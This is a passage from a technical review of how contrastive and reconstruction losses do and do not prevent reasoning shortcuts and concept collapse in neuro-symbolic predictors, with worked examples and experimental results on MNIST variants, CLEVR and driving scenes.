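Other methods try to find individual false negatives. *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation* (2020) looks for them by comparing the negatives with additional copies of the anchor, then drops the ones it finds from the denominator. *Incremental False Negative Detection for Contrastive Learning* (2021) assigns provisional labels to the images and either drops negatives with the anchor's label or treats them as positives. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops any negative whose similarity to the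 positive exceeds a threshold.

These filters are risky if they rely on the concept predictions. If the extractor labels both 0 and 6 as 3, every 6 looks like a false negative for a 0, and the filter removes the comparisons that could correct the error. If the extractor gives all images the same label, a threshold filter removes every negative and leaves only the positive pair in the denominator, so the loss is zero, its minimum. A developer would need a separate network to find the false negatives, and that network would already have to tell the concepts apart.

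More varied batches can also reduce false negatives. *Learning from Failures* (2026) merges several image collections before drawing batches, since one of them has only two classes. This is seldom an option for a neuro-symbolic predictor, because its training data all involve the same small set of concepts.

### A shortcut with a lower loss than the truth

Even without false negatives or splitting, the choice of similarity measure can favour a shortcut. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and each scene is represented as (pedestrian, red light). Half the training scenes are clear roads, (0, 0), and half are red lights with no pedestrian, (0, 1). The extractor must predict (0, 0) for a clear road, because any other prediction would stop the car. For a red light, it can predict (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1).

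Let the similarity of two scenes be the share of concepts on which their predictions agree. Cosine similarity gives exactly this if the developer writes each concept as a pair of probabilities, for yes and no, and joins the pairs end to end. Half of the other scenes are of the anchor's own kind and have similarity 1. The other half have some similarity s, so the last term of the large-batch loss is log(½e^(1/τ) + ½e^(s/τ)). At τ = 0.5 this gives:

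| Prediction for a red light | Similarity to a clear road | Last term of the contrastive loss | Lowest content term of the reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the truth | 0.5 | 1.620 | 0 |
| (1, 0), a pedestrian instead | 0.5 | 1.620 | 0 |
| (1, 1), a pedestrian as well | 0 | 1.434 | 0 |

All three maps yield the right labels, so any positive weight on the contrastive loss makes the last one the only optimum. The trained car would report a pedestrian at every red light. The reconstruction loss doesn't distinguish among the three, because each keeps red lights distinct from clear roads.

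The loss is lower for (1, 1) because this prediction differs from a clear road in both concepts instead of one. A graded similarity favors such duplication wherever the rules don't fix a concept's value. Lowering the temperature shrinks the gap in loss from 0.186 at τ = 0.5 to 0.007 at τ = 0.1, but never eliminates it.

More varied data help only in part. If the data also include pedestrians with no red light, and all three kinds of scene are equally common, every injective map that gets the labels right has the same loss. But if half of the scenes are clear roads and a quarter each are red lights and pedestrians, the last term is lower for an extractor that still predicts (1, 1) for red lights and gets everything else right (1.382) than for the correct extractor (1.430).

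A developer can remove this preference by counting two scenes as similar only if every concept agrees, for example by using the probability that independent draws from the two predictions match on all concepts. The three maps in the table then tie at 1.434, so the loss no longer favours the shortcut, but it doesn't rule it out either. However, this all-or-nothing comparison of pairs allows labelling both 0 and 8 as 4 in MNIST-EvenOdd, which the graded similarity ruled out.

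### Alterations that change or erase a concept

An extractor can lower the contrastive loss by ignoring whatever the alterations change, including things the rules need. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If the training program turns some copies upside down, some positive pairs consist of a 6 and a 9, and keeping the two digits apart adds 2 to the loss for each such pair at τ = 0.5. Merging them adds 0.329 for every image of either digit. Merging gives the lower loss once more than about 16% of the positive pairs made from 6s and 9s are mixed, which happens if the program turns one copy in eleven upside down. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues also warn that rotation can turn one digit into another.

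Augmentations can also change the concepts in street scenes. Mirroring an image of a road swaps the left and right lanes, which are separate concepts in BDD-OIA. A random crop can remove a small traffic light, and the loss then trains the extractor to make the same prediction with and without it.

Colour changes are the hardest case because contrastive learning often depends on them. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, explain that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them without recognising any object. Randomly shifting the colours prevents this, and the learned features are much worse without the shifts. But a shift strong enough to turn red into green also erases the difference between a red traffic light and a green one. The theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues implies that an encoder meeting its conditions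 loses this difference, because the encoder's output can't depend on anything the alterations may change.

The label loss would penalise such an error, because the car must stop at red and may go at green. The two losses would then have no common optimum, and the outcome would depend on their weights. A developer could instead shift the colours of everything except the traffic light, but that requires knowing where the light is, so contrastive learning would need the same bounding boxes that reconstruction needs in these scenes.

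### Easy features crowd out others

Alterations that change too little can cause a different failure, which researchers call feature suppression. If the alterations leave several of an image's features intact, the network may learn the easiest one and ignore the rest.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that for every feature of an image, an encoder can reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss whether it distinguishes the feature's values or ignores them. They assume that an image has several independent features, each spread uniformly over a sphere, and they take the limit of many negatives. For example, an encoder that outputs only colour can reach the lowest loss, as can one that outputs only shape, because each gives both copies of an image the same vector and spreads the vectors evenly.

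They tested the consequences on artificial images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Across 33 encoders trained with different settings, a lower contrastive loss went with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture. On photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the objects. A developer who picks the model with the lowest contrastive loss may therefore pick the one with the worst concepts.

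Chen and colleagues measured how easily one feature can keep contrastive learning from learning another. They added channels to MNIST images that encoded a random number, which the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits of this number were enough to stop contrastive learning from recognising the digits, with every contrastive loss they tried. The number already distinguishes most images in a batch, so learning the digits can hardly lower the loss further. A variational autoencoder of the same size was far less affected, since it has to reconstruct the digit as well as the number.

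Both losses have trouble with small objects, so the autoencoder's advantage may not extend to them. Chen and colleagues placed two digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels, kept one at 20 by 20 and enlarged the other. They trained a linear classifier on features learned with a contrastive loss. At a temperature of 0.2, its accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% when both digits were the same size to 24.9% when the other measured 60 by 60. An untrained network reached about 17%. A temperature of 0.05 delayed the drop, but accuracy was still only 39.9% when the larger digit measured 80 by 80. Networks trained on labels stayed at 99% at every size.

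Accuracy stayed near 99% with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects wasn't the cause. The small digit covered about 3% of the canvas, roughly thirty times the share of a small traffic light in a dashcam frame. A neuro-symbolic predictor also has a label loss that rewards the extractor for detecting the light, but none of these contrastive experiments included one.

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studies which of the solutions that tie for the lowest loss training finds, using linear networks and a contrastive loss with squares instead of exponentials. When a network has too few outputs for all the features, some of these solutions still include the feature that defines the class. But the solution with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most, and gradient descent behaved the same way in the paper's simulations.

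On CIFAR-10 photographs with two random bits added, widening the network by raising its width parameter from 4 to 128 increased accuracy on the finer classes from 34% to 77%. A concept layer can't be widened this way because the rules fix its size. Widening also doesn't always help. Xue and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest weights ignores the class at any width if each image has its own irrelevant feature, such as a unique background, and the alterations disturb the class more than the background.

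Their results on combined losses are more encouraging for neuro-symbolic predictors. A contrastive loss that treats all images with the same label as positives tends to merge the subclasses within each label. A network trained on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels learned many of the 100 finer classes, but lost them after about 200 passes through the data. Adding an ordinary contrastive loss raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26% to 41%. Adding the label-based loss to the ordinary one raised accuracy from 61% to 79% in the test with MNIST and random bits. A neuro-symbolic predictor also combines coarse labels with a contrastive loss, but its labels act through rules, which the experiments and the supporting theorem don't include.

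### Attempts to prevent suppression

Making the comparisons harder is an obvious but partial remedy. When Robinson and colleagues lowered the temperature or chose negatives that resembled the anchor, the encoders learned shape and texture better but colour worse. To explain this, they prove that in the extreme case where all the images in a comparison share certain features, every encoder that minimises the loss ignores those features.

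Their own method, implicit feature modification, changes the learned vectors instead. It moves each negative a small distance ε towards the anchor and the positive the same distance away from it. For vectors of length 1, this adds ε to every negative similarity and subtracts ε from the positive one. The features the network already uses are then no longer enough to tell the images apart, which pushes the network to learn others. Training on the average of the original and modified losses reduced suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images.

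Some later methods choose each anchor's negatives from its own cluster, as *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes in its review of the field. In neuro-symbolic training, the developer can do something similar by choosing negatives with the same label as the anchor. The label loss already separates inputs with different labels, and it would protect the features needed to predict the label. In MNIST-EvenOdd, however, this choice of negatives would raise the share of false negatives for a pair with the sum 6 from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4.

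*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) trains in stages, each adding features that earlier stages missed. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes feature suppression to the uniformity term, which a single evenly spread feature can satisfy. It proposes a looser way of matching distributions.

None of these methods identifies which features the rules need. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) explicitly defines suppression relative to a chosen list of target features. For a concept extractor, the list would be the concepts, and checking whether the extractor has captured them all requires concept labels.

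### Where the loss is attached

Most contrastive methods apply the loss to the outputs of a projection head, a small network added after the hidden features, but later use the hidden features themselves. Chen and colleagues note that the features before the head are much better for recognition than those after it. Developers who use a standard implementation may therefore attach the loss to a hidden layer or a projection head and let a separate layer predict the concepts.

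A contrastive loss applied to a hidden layer does not guarantee against collapse in the concepts. Suppose the hidden layer places the ten digits in ten well-separated clusters. The concept layer can still map the clusters for 0 and 6 to the label 3, as in the MNIST-EvenOdd shortcut with t = 3. The contrastive loss does not depend on the concept layer, so it is as low as for the correct extractor. Good hidden features may make the right concepts easier to learn, and they should help if a few concept labels become available later. But to penalise collapse in the concepts, the loss has to compare the concept probabilities.

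A head can also satisfy a loss without the encoder learning anything. Sansone and Manhaeve (2024), in *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models*, trained SwAV, a method that groups images into clusters of equal size, on points from two circles. The encoder passed its input through unchanged, and the head divided the points with a straight line that cut both circles in half, so the clusters did not correspond to the circles. The alterations to the points were tiny random shifts, so only points very close to the line could change sides. This is the simplest form of concept splitting, combined with a merger of the two circles.

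### Losses without negatives

Dropping negatives and only requiring copies of an image to get the same prediction avoids the part of the trouble caused by false negatives. On its own, though, this requirement is useless, because an extractor that gives every image the same prediction meets it perfectly. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) analyses a similar loss, which matches inputs to learned vectors for their classes. Complete collapse is one of the minima of that loss, and training can also merge just two classes.

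Sansone (2023), in *The Triad of Failure Modes and a Possible Way Out*, adds two terms to prevent collapse. A balance term rewards the network for using all clusters equally often, and a generative term trains the same network to model what the images look like. Sansone and Manhaeve combine the same kinds of term with the requirement on copies in GEDI, a method they first introduced in 2022. They prove that the generative term excludes an encoder with a constant output, the balance term excludes putting every image in one cluster, and the requirement on copies excludes arbitrary exchanges of cluster labels between images. On two toy datasets, removing the balance term reduced agreement between clusters and true classes to zero. Removing the generative term did little harm on one dataset and moderate harm on the other.

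The proved guarantee is much weaker than injectivity. In the theorem, "cluster collapse" means that all inputs land in a single cluster, so an extractor that merges only 0 and 8 doesn't count as a failure. The balance term can also penalise partial merges if the extractor makes one prediction per digit. It compares the average prediction with a uniform distribution over the ten labels, and the penalty is infinite if a label never gets any probability. In MNIST-EvenOdd with a factorised extractor, all 34 maps that merge digits leave some label unused. Only the correct map and the full even–odd exchange avoid the infinite penalty, as with a contrastive loss on single digits. In practice, an extractor that merges digits can also avoid the infinite penalty by giving each unused label a small probability on every image.

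A balance term also needs the correct concept frequencies, a limitation Sansone and Manhaeve acknowledge. In the example with clear roads and red lights, a term that expects each concept to be true half the time would favour predicting (1, 1) for every red light. Both concepts are then predicted in exactly half the scenes, whereas the correct extractor never predicts a pedestrian. If there are more labels than concepts in the data, the term also rewards splitting one concept across several labels.

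In *Collapse-Proof Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Sansone, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2024) drop the generative term. They prove that when a network of unlimited capacity minimizes the other two terms, both copies of an image get the same prediction, each image belongs to one cluster with near certainty, and the clusters have the chosen sizes. The minimum value is known in advance, so a developer can check whether training has reached it, which is impossible with a reconstruction loss.

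But clusters of the right size can still contain the wrong images, because any feature that survives the alterations can divide the images evenly. Sansone and colleagues tested ten clusters on SVHN, a collection of photographs of the ten digits taken from house numbers. On a scale from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones, agreement between the clusters and the digits was only 0.11. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of objects, agreement was 0.28. Dropping negatives doesn't prevent feature suppression either. In a preliminary test, Chen and colleagues found that BYOL, a popular method without negatives, also fails when the images contain random bits.

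The rules can supply some of the missing information. Sansone and Manhaeve combined GEDI with DeepProbLog, replacing the requirement on copies with a logical constraint, and tested it on triples of MNIST images in which the third digit is the sum of the first two. The constraint alone gave 10% accuracy on single digits, because the network can satisfy it by labelling every image as 0. GEDI alone also gave about 10%, because nothing tied its clusters to the correct digits. Together they reached 42% with 100 triples, 96% with 1,000 and 97% with 10,000.

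This task has very few shortcuts, which helps to explain the high accuracy. If one network labels all three images and every sum up to 9 occurs, 0 + 0 = 0 requires α(0) = 0, and the other sums require α(n) = n · α(1) for every digit n. Since α(9) can't exceed 9, α(1) must be 0 or 1. The only optimal maps are therefore the correct one and the one that labels everything as 0, which the balance term excludes. Since no shortcut in this task merges only some digits or just renames them, the result is no evidence that GEDI would prevent either error.

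## What the experiments show

A model can predict every sum correctly while misidentifying every digit, so experiments on reasoning shortcuts need concept labels in the test set, even if training uses none. The choice of measure also matters, because some common measures can't detect certain shortcuts.

### Measuring concept quality

Most of these experiments use F1 scores. For the digit 4, precision is the share of images the model labels 4 that show a 4, and recall is the share of 4s that the model labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The concept F1 is the average over the ten digits, and the label F1 is the average over the possible answers. Scores here run from 0 to 100, so a concept F1 of 0.1 means the model gets almost no digit right.

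The collapse score measures how many concepts go unused. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues define it as

Cls = 1 − p/m

where m is the number of possible concept vectors (or single concepts, such as the ten digits) and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. An extractor that only ever predicts three of the ten digits scores 0.7. They point out that the score misses a shortcut that swaps the names of 0 and 1, because the model still uses both names.

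Five of the 36 optimal maps for MNIST-EvenOdd show how the measures differ. All five have a label F1 of 100. The other figures assume that all ten digits are equally common.

| Concept map | Concept F1 | Concept F1 after the best renaming | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true map (t = 6, s = 1) | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Full even–odd exchange (t = 1, s = 6) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 and 8 both labelled 4 (t = 2, s = 1) | 50 | 87 | 0.1 |
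| Even digits collapse into 3, 5 and 7 (t = 3, s = 1) | 37 | 37 | 0.5 |
| All digits collapse into 3, 5 and 7 (t = 3, s = 3) | 0 | 15 | 0.7 |

The third column matters because some studies rename the predicted concepts to match the true ones before computing F1. This makes sense if the model has to learn its own concepts, but renaming also gives the full exchange a perfect score.

A collapse score of 0 doesn't prove that the concept map is injective either. An extractor that ignored the digits and sorted the images by slant into ten groups would use all ten labels and score 0.

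### Three-bit parity

The parity experiment in the workshop paper by Marconato and colleagues is the cleanest test of reconstruction, because it involves no handwriting and no style code. The model rebuilt its input but still learned the wrong concepts.

The theory predicts this outcome. If training were equally likely to reach any of the 576 maps that satisfy both losses, it would find the true one only about once in 576 runs. Even if reordering and flipping the bits counted as correct, it would succeed only about once in 24 runs.

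Factorising the extractor worked much better on the same task. In the counting paper, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks without reconstruction until they had 30 models of each kind with a likelihood of at least 0.95. Factorisation reduced the share of models with shortcuts from 100% to zero on the parity task, and from 83–100% to zero on full MNIST-Addition.

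### Reconstruction on MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd is harder because shortcuts remain even with a factorised extractor. Marconato and colleagues trained the same three predictors on 6,720 pairs of images, with and without reconstruction, and averaged the results over ten runs.

They also tried adding an entropy penalty to the loss, which rewards the model for using all ten digits equally often across the dataset, and adding concept labels for the digits 4 and 9 only. This table gives the concept F1 for each combination, without and with reconstruction.

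| Other additions to the loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 53.9 → 38.1 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 → 1.9 | 21.5 → 61.5 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 → 96.2 | 41.5 → 47.2 | 98.6 → 98.5 |

The label F1 for the same runs was:

| Other additions to the loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
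|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 → 79.8 | 99.3 → 99.5 | 98.1 → 76.3 |
| Entropy | 98.1 → 75.4 | 99.4 → 99.6 | 81.9 → 97.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 → 84.0 | 99.3 → 99.3 | 98.1 → 98.1 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 → 95.4 | 99.4 → 99.5 | 98.2 → 98.1 |

On its own, reconstruction did nothing for the concepts of any predictor. It also made the sums worse for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks.

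### Surviving shortcuts or failed training?

These results have two possible explanations. Reconstruction may have worked as the theorem describes and left the model with one of the shortcuts that reconstruction can't rule out. Or training may never have reached a solution that minimises both losses, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

The experiment used a joint decoder, which in theory rules out every map except the true one and three shortcuts. Two of these shortcuts, including the full even–odd exchange, get every digit wrong, so a concept F1 near zero would fit the first explanation. But all of these maps also get every sum right, and DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not.

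If the reported spreads of 1.0 and 1.1 are standard deviations, none of the individual runs succeeded either. Among ten runs, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so no run of DeepProbLog with reconstruction alone had a label F1 above 83, and no such run of Logic Tensor Networks had one above 80. The surviving exchange can't explain the failure of these two predictors.

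The runs with concept labels support this conclusion. Labels for 4 and 9 fix both t and s, so only the true map satisfies both the sums and the labels. DeepProbLog still had a concept F1 of 0.1, and its best run got both 4 and 9 wrong, so the training must have failed. The similar result for Logic Tensor Networks is less informative. Concept labels interfered with the model's main objective, so Marconato and colleagues gave the labels a weight of only 0.01, and the results barely differ from those without them.

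For the Semantic Loss, it's harder to tell which explanation is right. Its label F1 stayed above 99, but in this implementation a separate neural layer predicts the sum from the extractor's outputs, and it can learn the right sum even if the predicted digits don't add up to it. In the best run with nothing added to the Semantic Loss, they didn't always add up. The model with reconstruction may have found the exchange, but its label F1 can't show whether it did.

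The counting paper's confusion matrices show how often the model assigns each label to each true digit. They come from the run with the highest label F1 in each setting, so they show the best case for the sums. With nothing added to them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both learned shortcuts that used only three digits. Only two of the 36 optimal maps do this. One (t = s = 3) labels everything 3, 5 or 7, and the other (t = s = 4) labels everything 2, 4 or 6. A random choice among the 36 maps would pick one of these two only 6% of the time, so training seems to favour heavy collapse.

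Reconstruction is supposed to penalise this collapse. If all 16 training pairs are equally common, the content term can't fall below 1.04 for the first map or 1.21 for the second. Yet the best DeepProbLog run with reconstruction and entropy again used only three digits, as did the best run with reconstruction and concept labels. In these runs, reconstruction did not prevent collapse, the only error it rules out according to the theorem.

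The style code may be part of the reason. To rebuild every pair despite the collapse, the decoder would need only 1.5 extra bits for the first map and 1.75 for the second, and the style code could hold up to 20 numbers. But leakage through the style code wouldn't by itself explain why the sums got worse, because the concepts would still be free to fit the sums as well as before. The drop in label F1 suggests that the reconstruction term also pulled the extractor away from good solutions, which agrees with the interference that Marconato and colleagues report.

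The choice of settings may have contributed. Marconato and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 10 for each added loss. They preferred the settings with the best label F1 on validation data, and then those with the lowest added loss. This procedure is realistic because it needs no concept labels, but it can't select for good concepts.

### Reconstruction in combination

Reconstruction helped most when concept labels had, in theory, already removed the shortcuts. With concept labels alone, the Semantic Loss learned little more than the two labelled digits, and its concept F1 was 21.5. Adding reconstruction raised the F1 to 61.5, and the best run got all but four digits right. The labels already left only one optimal map, so reconstruction must have helped training get closer to it.

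DeepProbLog improved in a similar way. With entropy and concept labels, its concept F1 averaged 88.0 and had a spread of 6.3 between runs. Some runs recovered every digit, while the one in the confusion matrix failed on 7. Adding reconstruction raised the average to 96.2 and cut the spread to 0.2. Marconato and colleagues treat a score below 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut, so with reconstruction DeepProbLog learned the right digits reliably instead of only in some runs. For the Semantic Loss with entropy and concept labels, reconstruction raised the score from 41.5 to 47.2, a gain smaller than the spread between runs.

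Adding reconstruction to entropy lowered the concept F1 of Logic Tensor Networks from 53.9 to 38.1 but raised their label F1 from 81.9 to 97.9. With entropy alone, the model got many digits right but didn't solve the task properly. With both, the best run learned the odd digits correctly and a shortcut for the even ones. Mappings like this have a concept F1 between 33 and 50, which is consistent with the average of 38.1, though the runs varied a lot, with a spread of 16.7. Reconstruction seems to have helped the model solve the task, but through a shortcut.

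### When the model also learns the rules

Bortolotti and colleagues tested both losses on models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. Such a model can have a joint reasoning shortcut, meaning that it fits the training labels perfectly but its concepts and rules differ from the true ones by more than a consistent change of names.

The main task in these experiments, MNIST-SumParity, is to predict whether the sum of two digits is even or odd. Even with the rule given and a factorised extractor, there are 2 · 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, optimal maps α, because α can send each digit to any digit of the same parity, or send each digit to any digit of the opposite parity. If the model also learns the rule, it can reduce each image to "even" or "odd" and learn a table for combining the two labels.

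In one experiment, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then fit the data by turning even digits into 0 and odd digits into 1 and subtracting the second from the first, which gives −1 for the missing pairs. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then combines them with a simple learned layer, had a label F1 of 99 on the kinds of pairs it was trained on and 1 on the missing ones.

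Supplying every concept label raised the second figure only to 40, but also giving the model examples of the correct rule raised it to 97. Reconstruction and contrastive losses act only on the concepts, so they probably couldn't have solved this problem either.

With all 100 pairs of digits in training, the models still learned poor concepts:

| Model on MNIST-SumParity | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse score | F1 of the learned rules |
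|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog with the correct rule | 99 | 43 | 0.36 | – |
| DeepProbLog with learned rules | 99 | 7 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 94 | 7 | 0.80 | 52 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90 | 9 | 0.66 | 54 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 99 | 49 | 0.01 | 53 |

The concept F1 here allows for renaming. Deep Symbolic Learning learns a table of rules with fuzzy logic. A rule score of about 50 is no better than chance, because the answer is either even or odd.

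The second and third rows almost exactly match the simplest shortcut, in which the extractor uses one label for all even digits and another for all odd digits. This shortcut has a collapse score of 0.8. After the best renaming, each label has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 33. The other eight digits score 0, so the average F1 over all ten digits is about 7. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find solutions simpler than the intended one.

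The self-explainable neural network is the only model in the table with a reconstruction loss, and it hardly collapsed. But it also computes a separate weight for each concept directly from the image, so information about parity can reach the answer without passing through the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues think these weights, rather than the reconstruction loss, prevented the collapse, since reconstruction had no effect when they tested it on other models.

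### Testing both losses with learned rules

For those tests, they added reconstruction, InfoNCE, entropy or all three to the concept bottleneck model and to DeepProbLog with learned rules. They varied the share of concept labels from 0% to 100%, used five random seeds, and kept only the models with the best label F1 on validation data. Poor label accuracy therefore can't explain these results, though it could explain those on MNIST-EvenOdd.

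InfoNCE compared the predicted concept distributions, as the theory requires, instead of a hidden layer. It had a weight of 0.1, and the alterations were random crops, colour and brightness changes, and blurring. Reconstruction had a weight of 0.01, well below the range of 0.1 to 10 that Marconato and colleagues searched when they tested reconstruction alone on MNIST-EvenOdd.

None of the three additions improved the concept F1 or the learned rules, even when all were combined. Only InfoNCE clearly reduced collapse, and it did so consistently. This supports the claim that a contrastive loss keeps a model from using too few concepts.

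In theory, if every digit had its own label and all 100 pairs occurred in training, the data would determine the correct answer for every pair of labels. The learned rules would then be right, and renaming the labels would make the concept F1 perfect. Neither happened, so the models with InfoNCE must have used more labels without giving each digit its own.

Concept splitting could produce this result. Cropping, blurring and brightness changes leave the slant of a digit unchanged. A model could sort all the odd digits into five groups by slant, do the same with the even digits, and still get every parity right. If the groups were equally large and the alterations never moved an image between them, the model would have the same InfoNCE loss as the correct one. Its collapse score would be 0, but its concept F1 would be only 20 if slant were unrelated to the digit. Bortolotti and colleagues didn't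 test this explanation. Rotating the digits slightly during training would be a simple test, because it would make sorting by slant less stable.

They also tested InfoNCE on CLEVR, where each artificial scene contained two to four objects. An object detector cut out the objects, and the extractor processed each one separately. Without InfoNCE, the concept bottleneck model had a label F1 of 99, a concept F1 of 19 and a collapse score of 0.35. They tried only this loss on CLEVR because it had worked best on digits, and they describe the results as similar.

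The rules for CLEVR's three classes mention blue and yellow but none of the other six colours. Even with the rules given, the labels therefore can't determine which of those six colours is which, and neither loss can supply the missing names.

### Gaps in the evidence

The table of remedies in the survey by Marconato and colleagues lists contrastive learning as not evaluated on any group of tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues did test InfoNCE on CLEVR and on a digit task, but only with learned rules, so their tests don't show how well it works in a predictor with fixed rules.

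The table reports a result for reconstruction only on digit addition, where it has a tick. The tick seems to mean that reconstruction prevents all shortcuts. If so, it conflicts with the results on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition task on which reconstruction alone never raised the concept F1 above 0.1. The claim can hold when every shortcut collapses different digits into one concept, as in MNIST-Half with a per-digit decoder, but not for all digit-addition tasks.

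The closest evidence for driving scenes concerns the entropy penalty, which, like reconstruction and contrastive losses, discourages collapse without concept labels. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found that the penalty raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 48.1, while concept labels raised it to 60.5. Even with the penalty, the model mapped all the true concept vectors for some actions to a single prediction. Reconstruction and contrastive losses might do better or worse, since they compare individual scenes while the entropy penalty uses only averages.

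In their work on prototypes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia report both concept F1 and collapse for several remedies on Kand-Logic, a task with Kandinsky scenes. Reporting both would be especially useful in a test of InfoNCE with fixed rules on MNIST-EvenOdd. If the loss compared single digits and training succeeded, the model should learn either the true map or the full exchange. The collapse score would be 0 in both cases, so only the concept F1 before renaming would distinguish them.

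## Costs, implementation and combinations

At best, either loss rules out collapse. Developers can therefore find out what it could achieve on a task before training, by counting the optimal maps that remain once collapse is forbidden. If more than one remains, better tuning can't remove the others, and the developer needs another source of information about the names.

### Checking the task first

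The program countrss represents a concept map as a table of zeros and ones. For MNIST-EvenOdd with a factorised extractor, the table has ten rows for the true digits and ten columns for the predicted ones. Each row contains exactly one 1, and every training sum adds a condition on two rows. To model a per-digit reconstruction or contrastive loss, the developer adds the condition that no column contains two 1s. This condition takes 450 short clauses, one for each pair of rows in each column, and cuts the number of solutions from 36 to 2.

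A joint decoder adds the condition that no two training pairs share both predicted digits. Only pairs with the same sum could share both, so there are 40 comparisons to write down. Four maps satisfy all of them.

According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, the estimate from countrss is close to the true count with high probability. This is accurate enough for comparing tasks with millions of shortcuts. The exact test by Takemura and colleagues is better for finding out whether any shortcut remains. It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the user states conditions and a solver lists every solution. The test first checks that the intended map satisfies the rules, then excludes this map and searches for others that do.

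A developer can run the test with and without requiring the map to be one-to-one. For MNIST-Half, the requirement reduces the number of maps from three to one, so a per-digit loss could in principle solve that task.

The one-to-one requirement reflects what the losses enforce only if every concept occurs in training. If one digit never appears, the test assigns it the last unused name by elimination, but neither loss enforces that assignment. The test also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum and that no digit information leaks through the style code, so its result is a best case.

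### Computation and tuning

In the networks that Marconato and colleagues used for MNIST-EvenOdd, the single-digit extractor has about 680,000 weights. The decoder's three convolutional layers have about 197,000, and a layer to expand its 40 inputs to the required size would add about 110,000. Rebuilding a pair of digits takes about 30% as many multiplications as recognising it.

With a contrastive loss, the extractor processes two altered copies of each image. This doubles the computation if the label loss uses the same copies, and triples it if the label loss uses the unaltered image. Comparing the predictions adds less than 0.1% in a batch of 256 pairs. On this task, a contrastive training step therefore takes more computation than one with reconstruction, although the program is simpler.

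The balance may differ for street scenes, where a decoder has to produce far more pixels. But in the BDD-OIA setup of Marconato and colleagues, the extractor receives precomputed features instead of images, so contrastive learning with altered images would require running the object detector again on every copy or storing features for a fixed set of copies.

| | Reconstruction | Contrastive loss |
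|---|---|---|
| Extra network | Decoder and style code | None |
| Extra computation on MNIST pairs | About 30% | 100% to 200% |
| Settings besides the weight | Decoder, size of the style code and penalty on it, sampling temperature | Temperature, batch size, alterations, similarity measure |
| Effect of a smaller batch | Noisier gradients | Noisier gradients and fewer comparisons |
| What the developer must know | Where the objects are and how much their style varies | Which changes leave every concept intact |

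Batch size matters most when memory is short. A developer can split a batch into four parts and add up the gradients without changing the reconstruction loss. But with InfoNCE, each image is then compared with only a quarter of the others, unless the program stores predictions from the other parts.

Tuning requires training the model many times. For each added loss, Marconato and colleagues tried six weights and five learning rates, or up to 30 settings per predictor. When they combined several losses, they kept the best individual weights and tuned only an overall strength. A full search over three weights would have required 216 combinations for each learning rate. InfoNCE would add at least one more parameter to tune, the temperature.

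### Is a contrastive loss easier to optimise?

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues call contrastive learning "significantly easier to optimize" than reconstruction, but cite no experiment to support this. The claim is plausible because a contrastive loss doesn't require training a second network alongside the extractor, and its gradient reaches the concept probabilities directly, without sampling discrete concepts.

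There is good evidence that reconstruction is hard to optimise. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated the MNIST-EvenOdd experiment with reconstruction alone, DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks all had a collapse score of 0.70, with no visible variation between runs. The extractors used three of the ten digits. Any map that minimises both the label loss and the reconstruction loss uses nine or ten digits, so these runs didn't reach a joint optimum.

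Neither experiment included a contrastive loss, so evidence for the other half of the claim is missing. Bortolotti and colleagues found that InfoNCE reduced collapse where reconstruction failed, but their model also had to learn the rules, and they gave InfoNCE ten times the weight.

Some of the difficulty comes from the label loss itself, so it would also arise with a contrastive loss. Suppose a factorised extractor has settled on the shortcut with t = 3 and should move to the true value, t = 6. If it gradually shifts the probability of every even digit from the old prediction to the new one, each even training sum has a probability of only one half at the midpoint. The label loss for those pairs rises from 0 to log 2 and then falls again, and any added loss has to overcome that rise.

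A fair comparison would train models with each loss on MNIST-EvenOdd, using the same extractor, number of settings and random seeds. It could then report how many runs get every sum right while using all ten digits. If the extractor is factorised, making one prediction per digit, only the true map and the full exchange meet both conditions, so this count measures successful optimisation without concept labels.

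### Training procedures

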